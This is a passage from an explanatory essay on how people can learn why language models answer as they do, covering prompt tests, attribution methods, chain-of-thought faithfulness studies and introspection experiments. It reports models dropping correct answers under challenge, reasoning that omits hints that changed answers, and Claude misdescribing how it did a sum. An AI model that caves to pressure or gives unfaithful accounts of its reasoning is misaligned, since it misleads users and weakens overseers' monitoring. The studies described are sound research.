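*Not One Belief* (2026) found that uninformative challenges made models abandon correct answers to factual questions but did not lead them to correct wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) may explain why studies disagree about the effect of such challenges. It found that the balance between correction and sycophancy depended on how much the model could write before answering, and that even an uninformative challenge could help a model that had room to reason.

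A user who sees the answer change therefore can't tell from the change alone whether the model has recalculated. If the model shows its working, the working is worth checking. She would then know whether the new answer is right, but not what produced the old one. Huang and Zhang also write that their study provides no evidence about the models' internal mechanisms.

### Prompts that work regardless of their meaning

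Even if the user has avoided all of this and knows from proper testing that a prompt works, she may still be wrong about why. The obvious explanation, that the model followed what the prompt says, is not always true.

Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick tested this explanation in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021). They used small numbers of examples to train models to decide whether one sentence followed from another. They gave some models the examples with a sensible instruction, and others the examples with an irrelevant sentence or an instruction for a different task. Models trained with the irrelevant sentence did as well as those trained with the sensible instruction. But meaning had some effect, since the most misleading instructions, such as asking whether the sentiment was positive, made the results worse.

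Sewon Min and colleagues reported a similar result for worked examples in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022). People often include a few such examples in a prompt, such as eight product reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", before asking about a ninth. When Min and colleagues replaced the labels with random ones, accuracy barely fell. The examples helped mainly by supplying the possible labels, the kind of text and the format. A user who added correctly labelled examples and saw accuracy improve could wrongly conclude that the correct labels caused most of the improvement.

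Later work has narrowed this result. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that performance drops considerably when every label is wrong. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, repeated the random-label test on small models that had not been trained to follow instructions. In a task with four possible answers (dog, cat, bird or fish), accuracy was 78–92% with correct, balanced labels and 45–73% with random ones. When all eight examples had the same wrong label, accuracy fell to zero. In a simpler version with two answers, putting one correctly labelled example last restored accuracy to 100%, but putting it first had no effect. Someone who added that example at the end of a prompt would probably credit its content, even though its position mattered just as much.

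Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) found that changing a prompt's formatting without changing its meaning could also shift LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points (*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*).

That well-known figure is probably a poor guide to current models. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the apparent sensitivity came from how researchers scored the answers. A rigid scoring program may mark "the answer is Paris" wrong because it accepts only "B". With such scoring, one Google model's accuracy on a science test ranged from 25% to 90% over twelve versions of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model marked the answers instead, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Human markers broadly agreed with that model's marks.

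Even so, the human markers gave the same verdict, right or wrong, to the answers from all twelve prompts on only 73% of the questions. The evidence on newer and larger models is mixed. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that larger models within each family were less sensitive, as were models trained to follow instructions. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), which tested questions about images, found no consistent benefit from size and found substantial variation in versions of GPT-5.2.

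An average over many questions can also hide large effects on single ones. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, asked GPT-4o 198 hard science questions, 100 times each for every wording. Beginning the prompt with "Please answer" rather than "I order you to answer" made little difference overall, but it raised the success rate by 61 percentage points on one question and lowered it by 63 on another. The researchers could not explain why. A user who tried both wordings on only one of those questions could wrongly conclude that politeness generally helps or hurts.

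In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to write prompts unrelated to the task. They discarded any that contained words from a list of task-related terms, tested the rest, and had the model produce variations on the best ones. The surviving prompts concerned things like style, ritual or persona. With Qwen3.5-27B, the largest of the four models tested, these prompts averaged 73% over seven sets of questions, compared with 60% for a standard instruction to think step by step and 68% for a program that tailors prompts to each task. Unrelated prompts could also push models towards even numbers or the first option in a list, usually more effectively than a direct instruction.

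A prompt's success is not good evidence that the model used its meaning, since even a prompt about ritual can compete with the step-by-step instruction. The comparison has limits, though. The search kept the best of many candidates, while the step-by-step instruction had no such advantage. The standard prompts also did surprisingly badly on school-level maths, which suggests that answer length or format may account for part of the gain. On the smallest model, the unrelated prompts did slightly worse than the step-by-step instruction.

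### Why it feels like understanding

People are more willing to rely on a system when they have some control over it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to forecast outcomes such as students' test scores, and let them choose between their own forecasts and a statistical model's. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the model if they could adjust its forecasts. Being allowed to make small adjustments was nearly as attractive as being allowed to make large ones. Participants who could adjust the forecasts were also more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the model forecast better than they did.

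It was reasonable for people to use the model, since they made better forecasts when they did. Being able to adjust a forecast by a few points gave them control, which made them more confident, but they learned nothing about how the model had produced it.

There seems to be no direct equivalent of this experiment for chatbots, but interviews with users of generative AI suggest the same conclusion. *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (2026) found a disconnect between participants' confidence and their understanding of the tools. Five thought the generator searched for online images and combined them, and another five thought it retrieved pictures from an existing dataset. Participants tended to blame the prompt when a picture came out wrong. One said, "It's all about the prompt... not AI, just prompt".

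*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) reports interviews with twenty users of Microsoft's Copilot. Almost all had developed a strategy for writing prompts, and the strategies often contradicted each other. Some users broke a task into short prompts because they believed the tool missed details in long ones. A participant in the study of 3D scenes, however, had concluded that longer prompts worked better. When Copilot failed, the Copilot users frequently blamed themselves for not writing a better prompt.

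Self-blame of this kind makes a theory of prompting very hard to disprove. If users credit every good output to the prompt and blame every bad one on their wording, no result can count against the belief that wording decides everything, even when the cause was a random draw, an old draft in the conversation or a task the model can't do. The previous section described models that still missed a requested level of formality after four rounds of accurate feedback, a failure that is hard to blame on the person giving the feedback.

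### Testing one change at a time

The same tools can produce much better evidence if the user plans the comparison. She changes one thing, keeps everything else the same, starts each run in a fresh conversation, and decides in advance how many runs to do. For an everyday question, ten runs with each prompt may be enough to expose a useless rewording. If the old prompt succeeds three times and the new one eight, that is fairly good evidence that the new prompt is better. If the same eleven successes and nine failures were split at random into two groups of ten, the new prompt would come out at least this far ahead only about 3% of the time.

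More serious questions need more runs. Suppose an employer uses a language model to recommend applicants for interview and wants to know whether applicants' names affect its recommendations. The employer makes two copies of each of 200 CVs, identical except that one has a typically English name and the other a typically Pakistani name. The model assesses every copy separately.

| | Pakistani name: interview | Pakistani name: reject |
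|---|---|---|
| **English name: interview** | 90 | 26 |
| **English name: reject** | 10 | 74 |

In 164 pairs the recommendation is the same for both names. In 26 pairs only the copy with the English name gets an interview, and in 10 pairs only the copy with the Pakistani name does. Overall, 116 of the 200 copies with English names (58%) get an interview, compared with 100 of the 200 with Pakistani names (50%), a difference of 8 percentage points.

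How much of this could be chance? For paired results like these, the standard error of the difference is

√(26 + 10 − (26 − 10)² / 200) / 200

which comes to 0.029, or 2.9 points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of 8, from roughly 2 to 14 points. It excludes zero, so the employer has good evidence that names matter, although the effect could be small or quite large. Another way to see this is that, if names had no effect, the 36 pairs that differ should split about evenly, as coin tosses would. A split as uneven as 26 to 10, in either direction, would happen about 1% of the time.

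If the model's recommendations vary from run to run, some pairs would differ even if both copies had the same name, so the result does not mean that 26 particular applicants would lose an interview because of a Pakistani name. These random differences tend to cancel out in the average, but not for one applicant, so the employer has to run both copies of an applicant's CV many times to learn about that applicant. If the model recommended the English copy in 80 runs out of 100 and the Pakistani copy in 60, the difference would be 20 points, with an interval of about 8 to 32.

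An average of 8 points could also come from a small effect on every applicant or a large effect on borderline ones. Huang and Zhang saw the second pattern when they tested objections. An opposing opinion moved Sonnet 5 by about 25 points overall, but by 92 points on the ten dilemmas where its own verdicts were most divided. An employer would therefore want to look at the borderline CVs separately.

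The test also doesn't show which quality of the names the model is responding to. It might be ethnicity, religion or how common a name is in the model's training text. The employer can investigate by using many names and varying these qualities one at a time. The result applies only to this model, this prompt and CVs like these, so the employer would need to test a new version of the model again.

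Learning about one word on a form this way takes little work by scientific standards, and it doesn't require access to the weights. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) defends prompting as a research method on similar grounds, arguing that it often allows faster exploration with fewer resources than methods that require retraining a model.

### Scoring every part of the input

Unlike the employer, someone with no particular suspicion to test might want a score showing how much each word of a CV contributed to the decision. Several programs produce such scores by automating the same method of changing the input and watching the output.

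LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes many altered copies of one input, for example by deleting words at random, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple formula that adds up a score for each word present to approximate the model's outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The scores describe how the model behaves around that one input, as far as a simple sum can.

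Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in game theory in 1953 as a fair way to divide a joint payoff among players. When they are used to explain a model, the players are parts of the input and the payoff is the output. Suppose a model gives the probability that an applicant deserves an interview, based on a CV that may mention a degree, work experience, both or neither. The output is 0.2 with neither, 0.5 with only the degree, 0.3 with only the experience and 0.9 with both.

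To score the degree, add the two parts in each possible order and see how much the degree changes the output:

- If the degree comes first, the output goes from 0.2 to 0.5, a gain of 0.3.
- If the degree comes after the experience, the output goes from 0.3 to 0.9, a gain of 0.6.

The average, 0.45, is the Shapley value of the degree. For the experience, the gains are 0.1 and 0.4, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The two values add up to 0.7, the difference between having both parts and having neither.

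Twenty parts have more than a million combinations, so practical programs such as SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, estimate the averages. They also need a rule for treating a part as absent, and commonly replace it with values from other examples.

The scores are neat, but they leave out a good deal. In this example the degree and the experience are worth much more together than separately, and the scores give no hint of that. A model that behaves quite differently can have the same ones:

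| What the CV mentions | Model in the example | Another model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Degree only | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Experience only | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Shapley value of the degree** | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| **Shapley value of the experience** | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Suppose an applicant with both wants to know what would happen if she left out her experience. Her probability would fall from 0.9 to 0.5 in the model from the example, but stay at 0.9 in the other model. The Shapley value is 0.25 in both models, so she can't learn the answer from it.

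Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a far more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, for inputs that can take many values, such as an income. It covers any scoring method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over some comparison set. It is linear if, when the model just adds up a separate calculation for each part of the input, each part gets the score it would get from its own calculation alone.

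Suppose a bank's program looks only at income and gives an applicant a 60% chance of approval, when the average chance is 50%. Completeness requires the scores for all inputs to add up to that difference, so income, the only input, must score 0.1. The score would be 0.1 whether the chance of approval was rising or falling with income at that point, so a positive score does not imply that earning a little more would help.

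Bilodeau and colleagues show that two models can have the same score but behave differently near a given input. This holds for any score and any two kinds of behaviour, as long as the model could be one of a sufficiently varied class, such as ordinary neural networks. Anyone who uses only the score to decide which of the two behaviours a model has therefore cannot be sure of doing better than guessing.

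The theorem is about guarantees, and networks trained in practice might behave better than the worst case, so the researchers trained some on standard datasets to check. For questions such as whether increasing a feature would raise the output, SHAP came close to random guessing. LIME, which the theorem does not cover, sometimes did better on tables of data but was no better than guessing on images. The researchers recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly to find out, as the employer did with the 200 pairs of CVs.

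### Is that already an explanation?

One could reasonably object that the system is no longer a black box to the employer, who knows that changing the name would have changed the recommendation. The philosopher James Woodward argued in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that to explain an outcome is to show how it would have been different if its causes had been different. On this account, the name at least partly explains the recommendation.

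Woodward's account is persuasive, and the test result is a real explanation. A rejected applicant who learned that the same CV would have succeeded under another name would have learned the most important fact about her rejection, even if nobody told her about the model's attention layers. If opacity depends on how hard it is for people to know why outcomes arise, as Beisbart proposes, then the employer has made the system less opaque by running the test.

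Woodward's account gives much less support to ordinary refinement as a way of learning about the model, though. It calls for an intervention, which alters one possible cause without affecting the outcome by some other route. Swapping the name on a CV comes close to this, but adding three instructions to a conversation that already contains two failed drafts changes several possible causes at once.

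Even a good test explains the output in terms of the input. It shows which parts of the input made a difference and helps predict what the system will do with similar CVs, but it does not reveal the mechanism. The question of mechanism remains on Woodward's account, because the steps inside the model are causes too. Comparing CVs cannot settle how the recommendation would have differed if certain activations had been different while the CV stayed the same.

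## Can you learn why by asking the model?

An employer who wants to know why a language model rejected an applicant could test the model on 200 pairs of CVs, or she could just ask it. Chatbots nearly always answer such questions, and the answer tends to sound sensible, for instance that the CV shows little management experience. The answer may be correct, but the model generates it one token at a time, like all its output, so the employer needs some reason to believe that it describes why the model rejected the applicant.

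### A request for reasons is one more prompt

When a user types "Why did you reject this applicant?", the software adds the question to the transcript and the model computes a likely continuation. Training makes good-sounding explanations likely. The model first learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, including many passages in which people explain their decisions. Companies then train it further to produce outputs that people or grading programs rate highly. A grader can tell whether an explanation is clear and plausible, but normally can't compare it with the activations that led to the decision. So ordinary training can make explanations more convincing without making them more accurate about the computation.

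Suppose the user whose note to the landlord began with "Hi" asks the model why it chose that word. The model will probably reply that "Hi" suits a friendly note. That is a good reason to use the word, but the instruction to be friendly only made "Hi" more likely. The software then drew the word at random, so an accurate answer would have to mention the draw.

The reply could depend on the earlier computation, because attention can draw on the activations at earlier positions, including those where the model was writing the note. Some experiments suggest that replies occasionally do depend on it, but neither the model's design nor its ordinary training guarantees this.

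### Two accounts of one sum

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a clear example of a model explaining itself wrongly. Researchers asked Claude to add 36 and 59, then traced how groups of activations influenced one another to see how it did the sum. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the total. According to the technology site TechSpot, it combines approximations such as "40ish and 60ish" to get "92ish". The other path works out the last digit exactly, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

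When asked how it had reached its answer, Claude described the method schools teach. You add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add it to 3 and 5 to get 9.

This explanation describes a correct way to do the sum, but not the way Claude did it. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums from explanations that people had written, but had to find its own way of doing them during training. If so, the two skills developed separately, and we need not suppose that Claude knew its real method and hid it.

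The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people, too, often make up explanations of their own behaviour without realising it, so a colleague's account of her decision also deserves some doubt. But nobody treats her account as a view of the inside of her brain. Someone who thinks a chatbot stops being a black box once it has explained itself is treating its explanation as a view of its inner workings.

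Claude answered without writing any working. If it had written out the carrying first, the written digits would have been part of the input for the final answer, and the explanation might have been true. Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so their explanations could be more reliable.

### Planted hints

A chain of thought can influence the answer that follows it, but it may still leave out other things that influenced the answer. Researchers usually check for this by planting an influence of their own:

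1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. They ask again in a fresh conversation, with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours D.
3. They keep only the cases in which the answer switches to the one in the hint.
4. They read the reasoning in those cases and count how often it mentions the hint.

If 100 of 500 answers switch, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 40 of those 100, the faithfulness rate is 40%. The test works because the hint is the only planned difference between the two conversations, so a faithful explanation would have to mention it.

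Miles Turpin and colleagues published an early version of the test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In some of their prompts, the right answer to every worked example was option A. This pushed the models towards A on new questions, but their explanations did not mention the pattern.

Companies have since trained models to reason at length before answering. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long, careful-looking chain of thought is not evidence that it includes what influenced the answer.

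Both of those models date from early 2025. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the same kinds of hint on 12 models with published weights, including several newer ones. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds, for 41,832 runs in total. The faithfulness rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

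The models also acknowledged some kinds of hints more often than others. On average, they acknowledged 53.9% of the hints that cited an expert's opinion but only 35.5% of those that claimed the model had given a certain answer before. Young also describes a study in which Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 hints for 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A user who sees a model acknowledge a bad suggestion therefore can't assume that it will be as open about a good one.

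### What counts as mentioning a hint

These percentages depend heavily on how the researchers score the reasoning. Suppose a model writes, "The professor favours D. D also fits the data, because..." A program that searches for the word "professor" would count this as a mention of the hint. A stricter reader might not, because the text presents the data as the reason for choosing D. The search would also miss references to the hint that don't use the word, such as a remark that the person asking seems knowledgeable.

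Young scored the same 10,276 cases with three methods, and the overall faithfulness rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that cited an expert, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Young (2026) reports in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* that the choice of method could shift the rate by as much as 30 points for some comparisons. A claim such as "models hide their reasons 60% of the time" therefore means little without the scoring method. The ranking of models within one study is probably more reliable than any single figure, though a different scoring method could change the ranking too.

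The second of Young's papers covered 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. It searched for keywords separately in the model's reasoning and in its final answer.

| Where a keyword from the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| In the reasoning only | 55.4% |
| In the answer only | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

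The cases in the second row matter most to users, because many products hide the reasoning or show only a summary. In these cases, a user who saw only the answer might read a confident argument for D that doesn't mention the professor. Their share ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

The figure of 55.4% is probably too high, though. The keywords included "consistent", "source", "evaluation" and "sequence", and a chain of thought that runs to thousands of tokens about a science question could easily contain one of those by accident, while a short answer is much less likely to. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, did not use a single keyword in any of its 819 answers, but that may be because its answers can be very short. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) found that the same model gave a one-token reply, such as "B", to 62% of a set of medical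 questions. An answer that short leaves out all of the reasoning, including any mention of a hint.

### Useful reasoning with gaps in it

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that a chain of thought can be worth reading even when it omits a hint the model used. Following a hint that the answer is D takes no working, so a model can do it without writing anything down. But a model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces the next token. If a task needs more than that, the model has to write down intermediate steps, which people can read. A company that monitors a model for cheating on a long programming task may therefore learn a lot from its chain of thought.

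This seems right, but it does little to reassure the employer, because the influence she is worried about is much more like the planted hint than a long programming task. A name at the top of a CV could change the model's decision without the model having to work anything out, so she would learn almost nothing if the name were missing from its reasoning.

Researchers can also test whether the written steps affect the answer. Basu and Chakraborty deleted one sentence of reasoning at a time and checked whether the answer changed. It changed 87.5% of the time when OpenAI's o4-mini solved school maths problems, but 0.1% of the time when GPT-5.4 labelled film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers call the second kind of reasoning decorative.

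That conclusion goes further than the evidence. If a review calls a film "very, very slow" and the model makes the same point in five sentences, deleting any one of them won't change the answer, even if the five together determined it. The researchers' follow-up experiment fits this reading. When they gave three low-scoring models reviews that mixed praise and criticism, deleting a sentence changed the answer in 28% to 35% of cases.

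Even a model that mentioned every planted hint would only have identified a part of its input that mattered, which the employer could have found with a behavioural test. Claude, however, misdescribed how it computed the sum. To report on that computation, a model would need some access to its own activations.

### Can a model detect its own activations?

It is hard to test whether a model's reports about its internal states are accurate just by talking to it, because models can imitate what people have written about their own inner lives. A researcher needs to know what is in the model's activations to check its report against them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) solved this problem by putting a known concept into the activations himself, a method he calls concept injection.

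He first recorded a model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about dust." He then subtracted its average activations for the same prompt with other words in place of "dust", which left a pattern specific to dust. Suppose there were only three activations, with values of 4, 1 and 7 for dust and averages of 4, 3 and 2 for the other words. The pattern for dust would be 0, −2 and 5. To inject it at a strength of 2, he would add 0, −4 and 10 to the model's activations while it processes a different prompt.

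In that prompt, researchers told the model that they might inject thoughts into its activations and asked whether it detected one. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, said yes, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. The last condition matters because a model pushed towards the word "dust" might write the word and only then infer the injection from its own text.

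Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injected concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. It never claimed to detect one in 100 trials with no injection, so the successes are very unlikely to be guesses. In one of the failed trials, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the transcript as if the model had written it. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But if he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before that point, the model said it had meant to write the word. Its reply therefore depended on those earlier activations and not only on the text. The experiment also shows that such reports can be wrong, since the model claimed to have intended a word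 that Lindsey had inserted.

These are real signs of access to internal states, but they don't justify much trust in everyday explanations. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that even when a model correctly detects an injection, it may invent the details it adds, such as a remark that a thought feels "overly intense". The wording of the question also mattered. When he asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 replies to an injection suggested that it had noticed. Opus 4.1 is now an old model, and newer ones may do better, since the most capable models Lindsey tested had the best results.

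### What the reports may be tracking

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that in each of Lindsey's trials, either nothing unusual had happened or somebody had altered the model's activations. A model could therefore pass the test by registering that something was odd, without detecting that its activations had been altered.

Outsiders can't access Claude's activations, so the researchers used models with published weights. They added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept but the researchers did not change its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B did well on the original test, but they also often described the obsession prompts as injections. When the researchers gave them a separate option for a manipulated prompt, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

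Lindsey's test also required Claude to name the concept, which takes more than sensing that something is odd. However, adding a concept to the activations also pushes the model towards the corresponding word, which makes the concept easier to name. The new results show that a model could score highly on the original test with a much less impressive ability. They don't establish that Claude would make the same mistake as Llama.

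Singh and colleagues also argue that no score on such a test could show introspection in the strong sense, which requires the model to represent facts about its own states. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be very accurate without monitoring anything in this sense. The distinction matters less to the employer than to philosophers, because the employer would be happy with any report that reliably depended on the real cause of the decision.

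Earlier researchers had shown that models could learn to predict labels computed from their own activations, for example the activations produced when they read short descriptions of right and wrong actions. Singh and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could predict such labels just as well from the input words alone, so the models could have succeeded without any access to their activations.

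Ordinary self-explanations can be right for the same reason. If a model rejects a CV full of spelling mistakes, it can read the CV again and guess that the mistakes led to the rejection. The guess may well be correct, but a person or a different model could make it too, so it doesn't show that the model has any special knowledge of its own decision.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) also question how much access a successful report requires. They showed a model nine numbered sentences, altered its activations on one of them, and asked it which one. They also trained a linear probe, a simple formula, to identify that sentence from the activations. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

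| OLMo 3, 32 billion parameters | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released version | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The early model's activations contained the information, but its answers didn't reflect it. By the end of training they mostly did, and the model scored 89.6%. When the researchers altered the released model's activations at a slightly later layer, its score fell to 37.7%. The information is also easy to extract, since a probe did better than chance even on an untrained network with random weights. The steps of a model's reasoning are much harder to read off, so success on this task doesn't show that a model can report them.

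### Training for accurate self-reports

Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for describing its computation accurately, but researchers can design training that does. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". They ran each question with and without the hint to see whether it changed the answer, then trained a copy of the model to predict the result.

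The copy had to state whether the answer would change without the hint, and what it would change to. The researchers counted a reply as an exact match only if both parts agreed with the measurement.

| Who explained Qwen3-8B | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without the training | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with the training | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B with the training | 83.4% |

About half of the answers did depend on the hint, but the untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. The more interesting comparison is between the last two rows, where both models had the same training but the one explaining a copy of itself did far better. Li and colleagues found a similar but smaller gap when they replaced some of Qwen's activations with those from another prompt and asked for the effect on the output. The trained Qwen got 64.0% exactly right, compared with 54.1% for Llama. The simple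 classifier could match a model by reading the input, but Llama could not match Qwen here. This is fairly good evidence that a model can learn to use information about itself that others lack.

The explanations concern small, well-defined facts, such as whether removing a short hint changes a one-letter answer. The trained copy was still wrong about one time in six, and it was describing the original, unchanged model. Li and colleagues write that in high-stakes cases people must always check such reports against more rigorous methods. An employer with access to the original model could delete the hint and see whether the answer changes. A trained explainer would be most useful where there are too many possible causes to test each one.

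A model can also become better at describing itself without training on descriptions. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to make choices for invented characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would prefer. Each character had hidden weights for five qualities. A machine's total is the sum of its five qualities, each scaled from 0 to 1 and multiplied by its weight.

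Suppose a character has only two weights, −80 for noise and −40 for price. Machine A is quiet but expensive, with scaled values of 0.25 for noise and 0.75 for price, so its total is −20 − 30 = −50. Machine B is loud but cheap, with values of 0.75 and 0.125, so its total is −60 − 5 = −65. The character prefers A because its total is higher. If the model chooses A but reports that price mattered most, its report is wrong, because noise has the larger weight.

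The researchers worked out the model's real weights from its choices, and separately asked it how much each quality had mattered. Early in training, its choices already matched the hidden weights well, with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports had a correlation of only about 0.25 with the weights it was really using. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Someone who watched only the choices would have seen a modest improvement but missed that the reports had gone from nearly useless to quite good.

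Atkinson and colleagues then found that in models with accurate reports, the parts of the network that mattered for choosing overlapped more with the parts that mattered for reporting. The average similarity was 0.34, compared with 0.08 in models with inaccurate reports. If this also held for ordinary chatbots, researchers could judge a self-report without knowing the right answer. So far the measure separates the two groups only on average, and their scores overlap too much to establish whether any one model's reports are accurate.

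### What is a self-explanation good for?

A self-explanation can still be useful as a suggestion of what to test. Suppose the model's explanation for rejecting the applicant is a two-year gap in employment. The employer can test this as she tested the names, with two versions of the CV that differ only in the gap. A CV contains hundreds of details that might matter, so a good suggestion saves many trials even if it is only a guess based on the CV.

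If filling the gap makes no difference, the explanation may still be partly right. The applicant might have both a gap and too little experience. If either is enough for a rejection, the employer would have to change both to see any effect.

Many explanations are also valuable because the user can check the reasons given. If a model advises against paying an expense claim because the hotel bill appears twice, the user can check the claim and decide what to do without knowing what led the model to its advice. Claude's account of carrying the 1 is useful in the same way, because it shows that 36 and 59 make 95. Most people who ask a chatbot "why?" probably want this kind of help, and it hardly matters to them whether the reasons describe the model's computation.

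But a good reason can conceal an unfair decision. Suppose the model rejects an applicant with a Pakistani name and gives a two-year gap in the CV as the reason. The employer checks the CV, finds the gap and agrees that it is a reasonable ground for rejection. She does not learn that the model recommended applicants with English names and the same gap. She would have to compare CVs to find that out, and the model's explanation may give her no reason to suspect it.

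Comparing inputs won't settle every claim a model makes about itself, either. If Claude says it carried the 1, a list of correct sums can't refute it, because the school method gives the same totals. Anthropic's researchers found that this explanation was wrong only because they could examine the model's activations.

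## What can researchers read inside a model?

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's activations represent and how each set leads to the next. If they have the weights, they can record every activation, which gives them far better access than neuroscientists have to a brain.

### Why a single number tells you so little

Researchers can start by examining the activation of one unit at a time, and this sometimes works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a review of the field, describes how researchers in the mid-2010s found individual units in older language networks that tracked quotation marks or brackets. But many units respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has units, so it represents each concept as a pattern across many units, and the patterns overlap.

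Imagine a model with only two activations and three concepts:

| Concept, at a strength of 1 | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| French text | 1 | 0 |
| Recipes | 0 | 1 |
| Texas | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Suppose the model reads a passage and its activations are 3 and 4. These values match the pattern for Texas at a strength of 5, but they also match French text at a strength of 3 combined with recipes at a strength of 4. Neither number alone represents Texas, and even someone who knows all three patterns can't tell whether the passage is about Texas or is a recipe in French. Such exact coincidences are rare in real models because they have thousands of activations at each position, but researchers also have to start without knowing the patterns.

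### Probes

A researcher who already has a concept in mind can train a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Suppose she wants to know if a model's activations contain information about whether an applicant has children. She collects a few thousand CVs from people whose parental status she knows, runs the model on each one, and records the activations at one layer. She then trains the probe to predict parental status from those activations.

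Most probes multiply each activation by a weight, add the results and a constant, and convert the total to a probability. If the weights are 2 and −1, the constant is −3, and the activations are 3 and 1, the total is (2 × 3) + (−1 × 1) − 3 = 2. The probability is 1/(1 + e^−2), or about 88%.

The researcher tests the probe on CVs that she didn't use to train it. High accuracy shows that the layer contains the information in a form that is easy to extract. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) points out that this doesn't show that the model uses the information. The model might encode that an applicant has children without using that fact when it recommends people for interview.

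A complicated probe may also learn to infer the answer itself from other information in the activations. To check for this, researchers can train the same kind of probe on labels assigned at random. If it learns those almost as well, its success with the real labels is weak evidence about the model. The previous section's probe, which did better than chance on an untrained network, is another reason to make comparisons like this.

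Probes take little compute, so a company can run them on every conversation. Their main drawback is that each probe detects only what it was trained to detect. A probe for parenthood will not reveal that the model also represents the applicant's age, so somebody has to think to train another probe for age.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to look for concepts inside a model without listing them in advance. They run the model on a large body of text, record its activations, and train the autoencoder on them. The encoder converts each set of activations into strengths for many candidate features, with most of the strengths at zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's pattern by its strength and adds up the results to rebuild the original activations.

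Training adjusts the encoder and the patterns to make this quantity as small as possible:

squared reconstruction error + λ × (sum of the strengths)

The constant λ sets how heavily training penalises the use of features. Suppose λ is 0.1, the activations are again 3 and 4, and the autoencoder has already learned the three patterns in the table.

| Explanation | Reconstruction error | Sum of strengths | Total |
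|---|---|---|---|
| French text at 3, recipes at 4 | 0 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Texas at 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |

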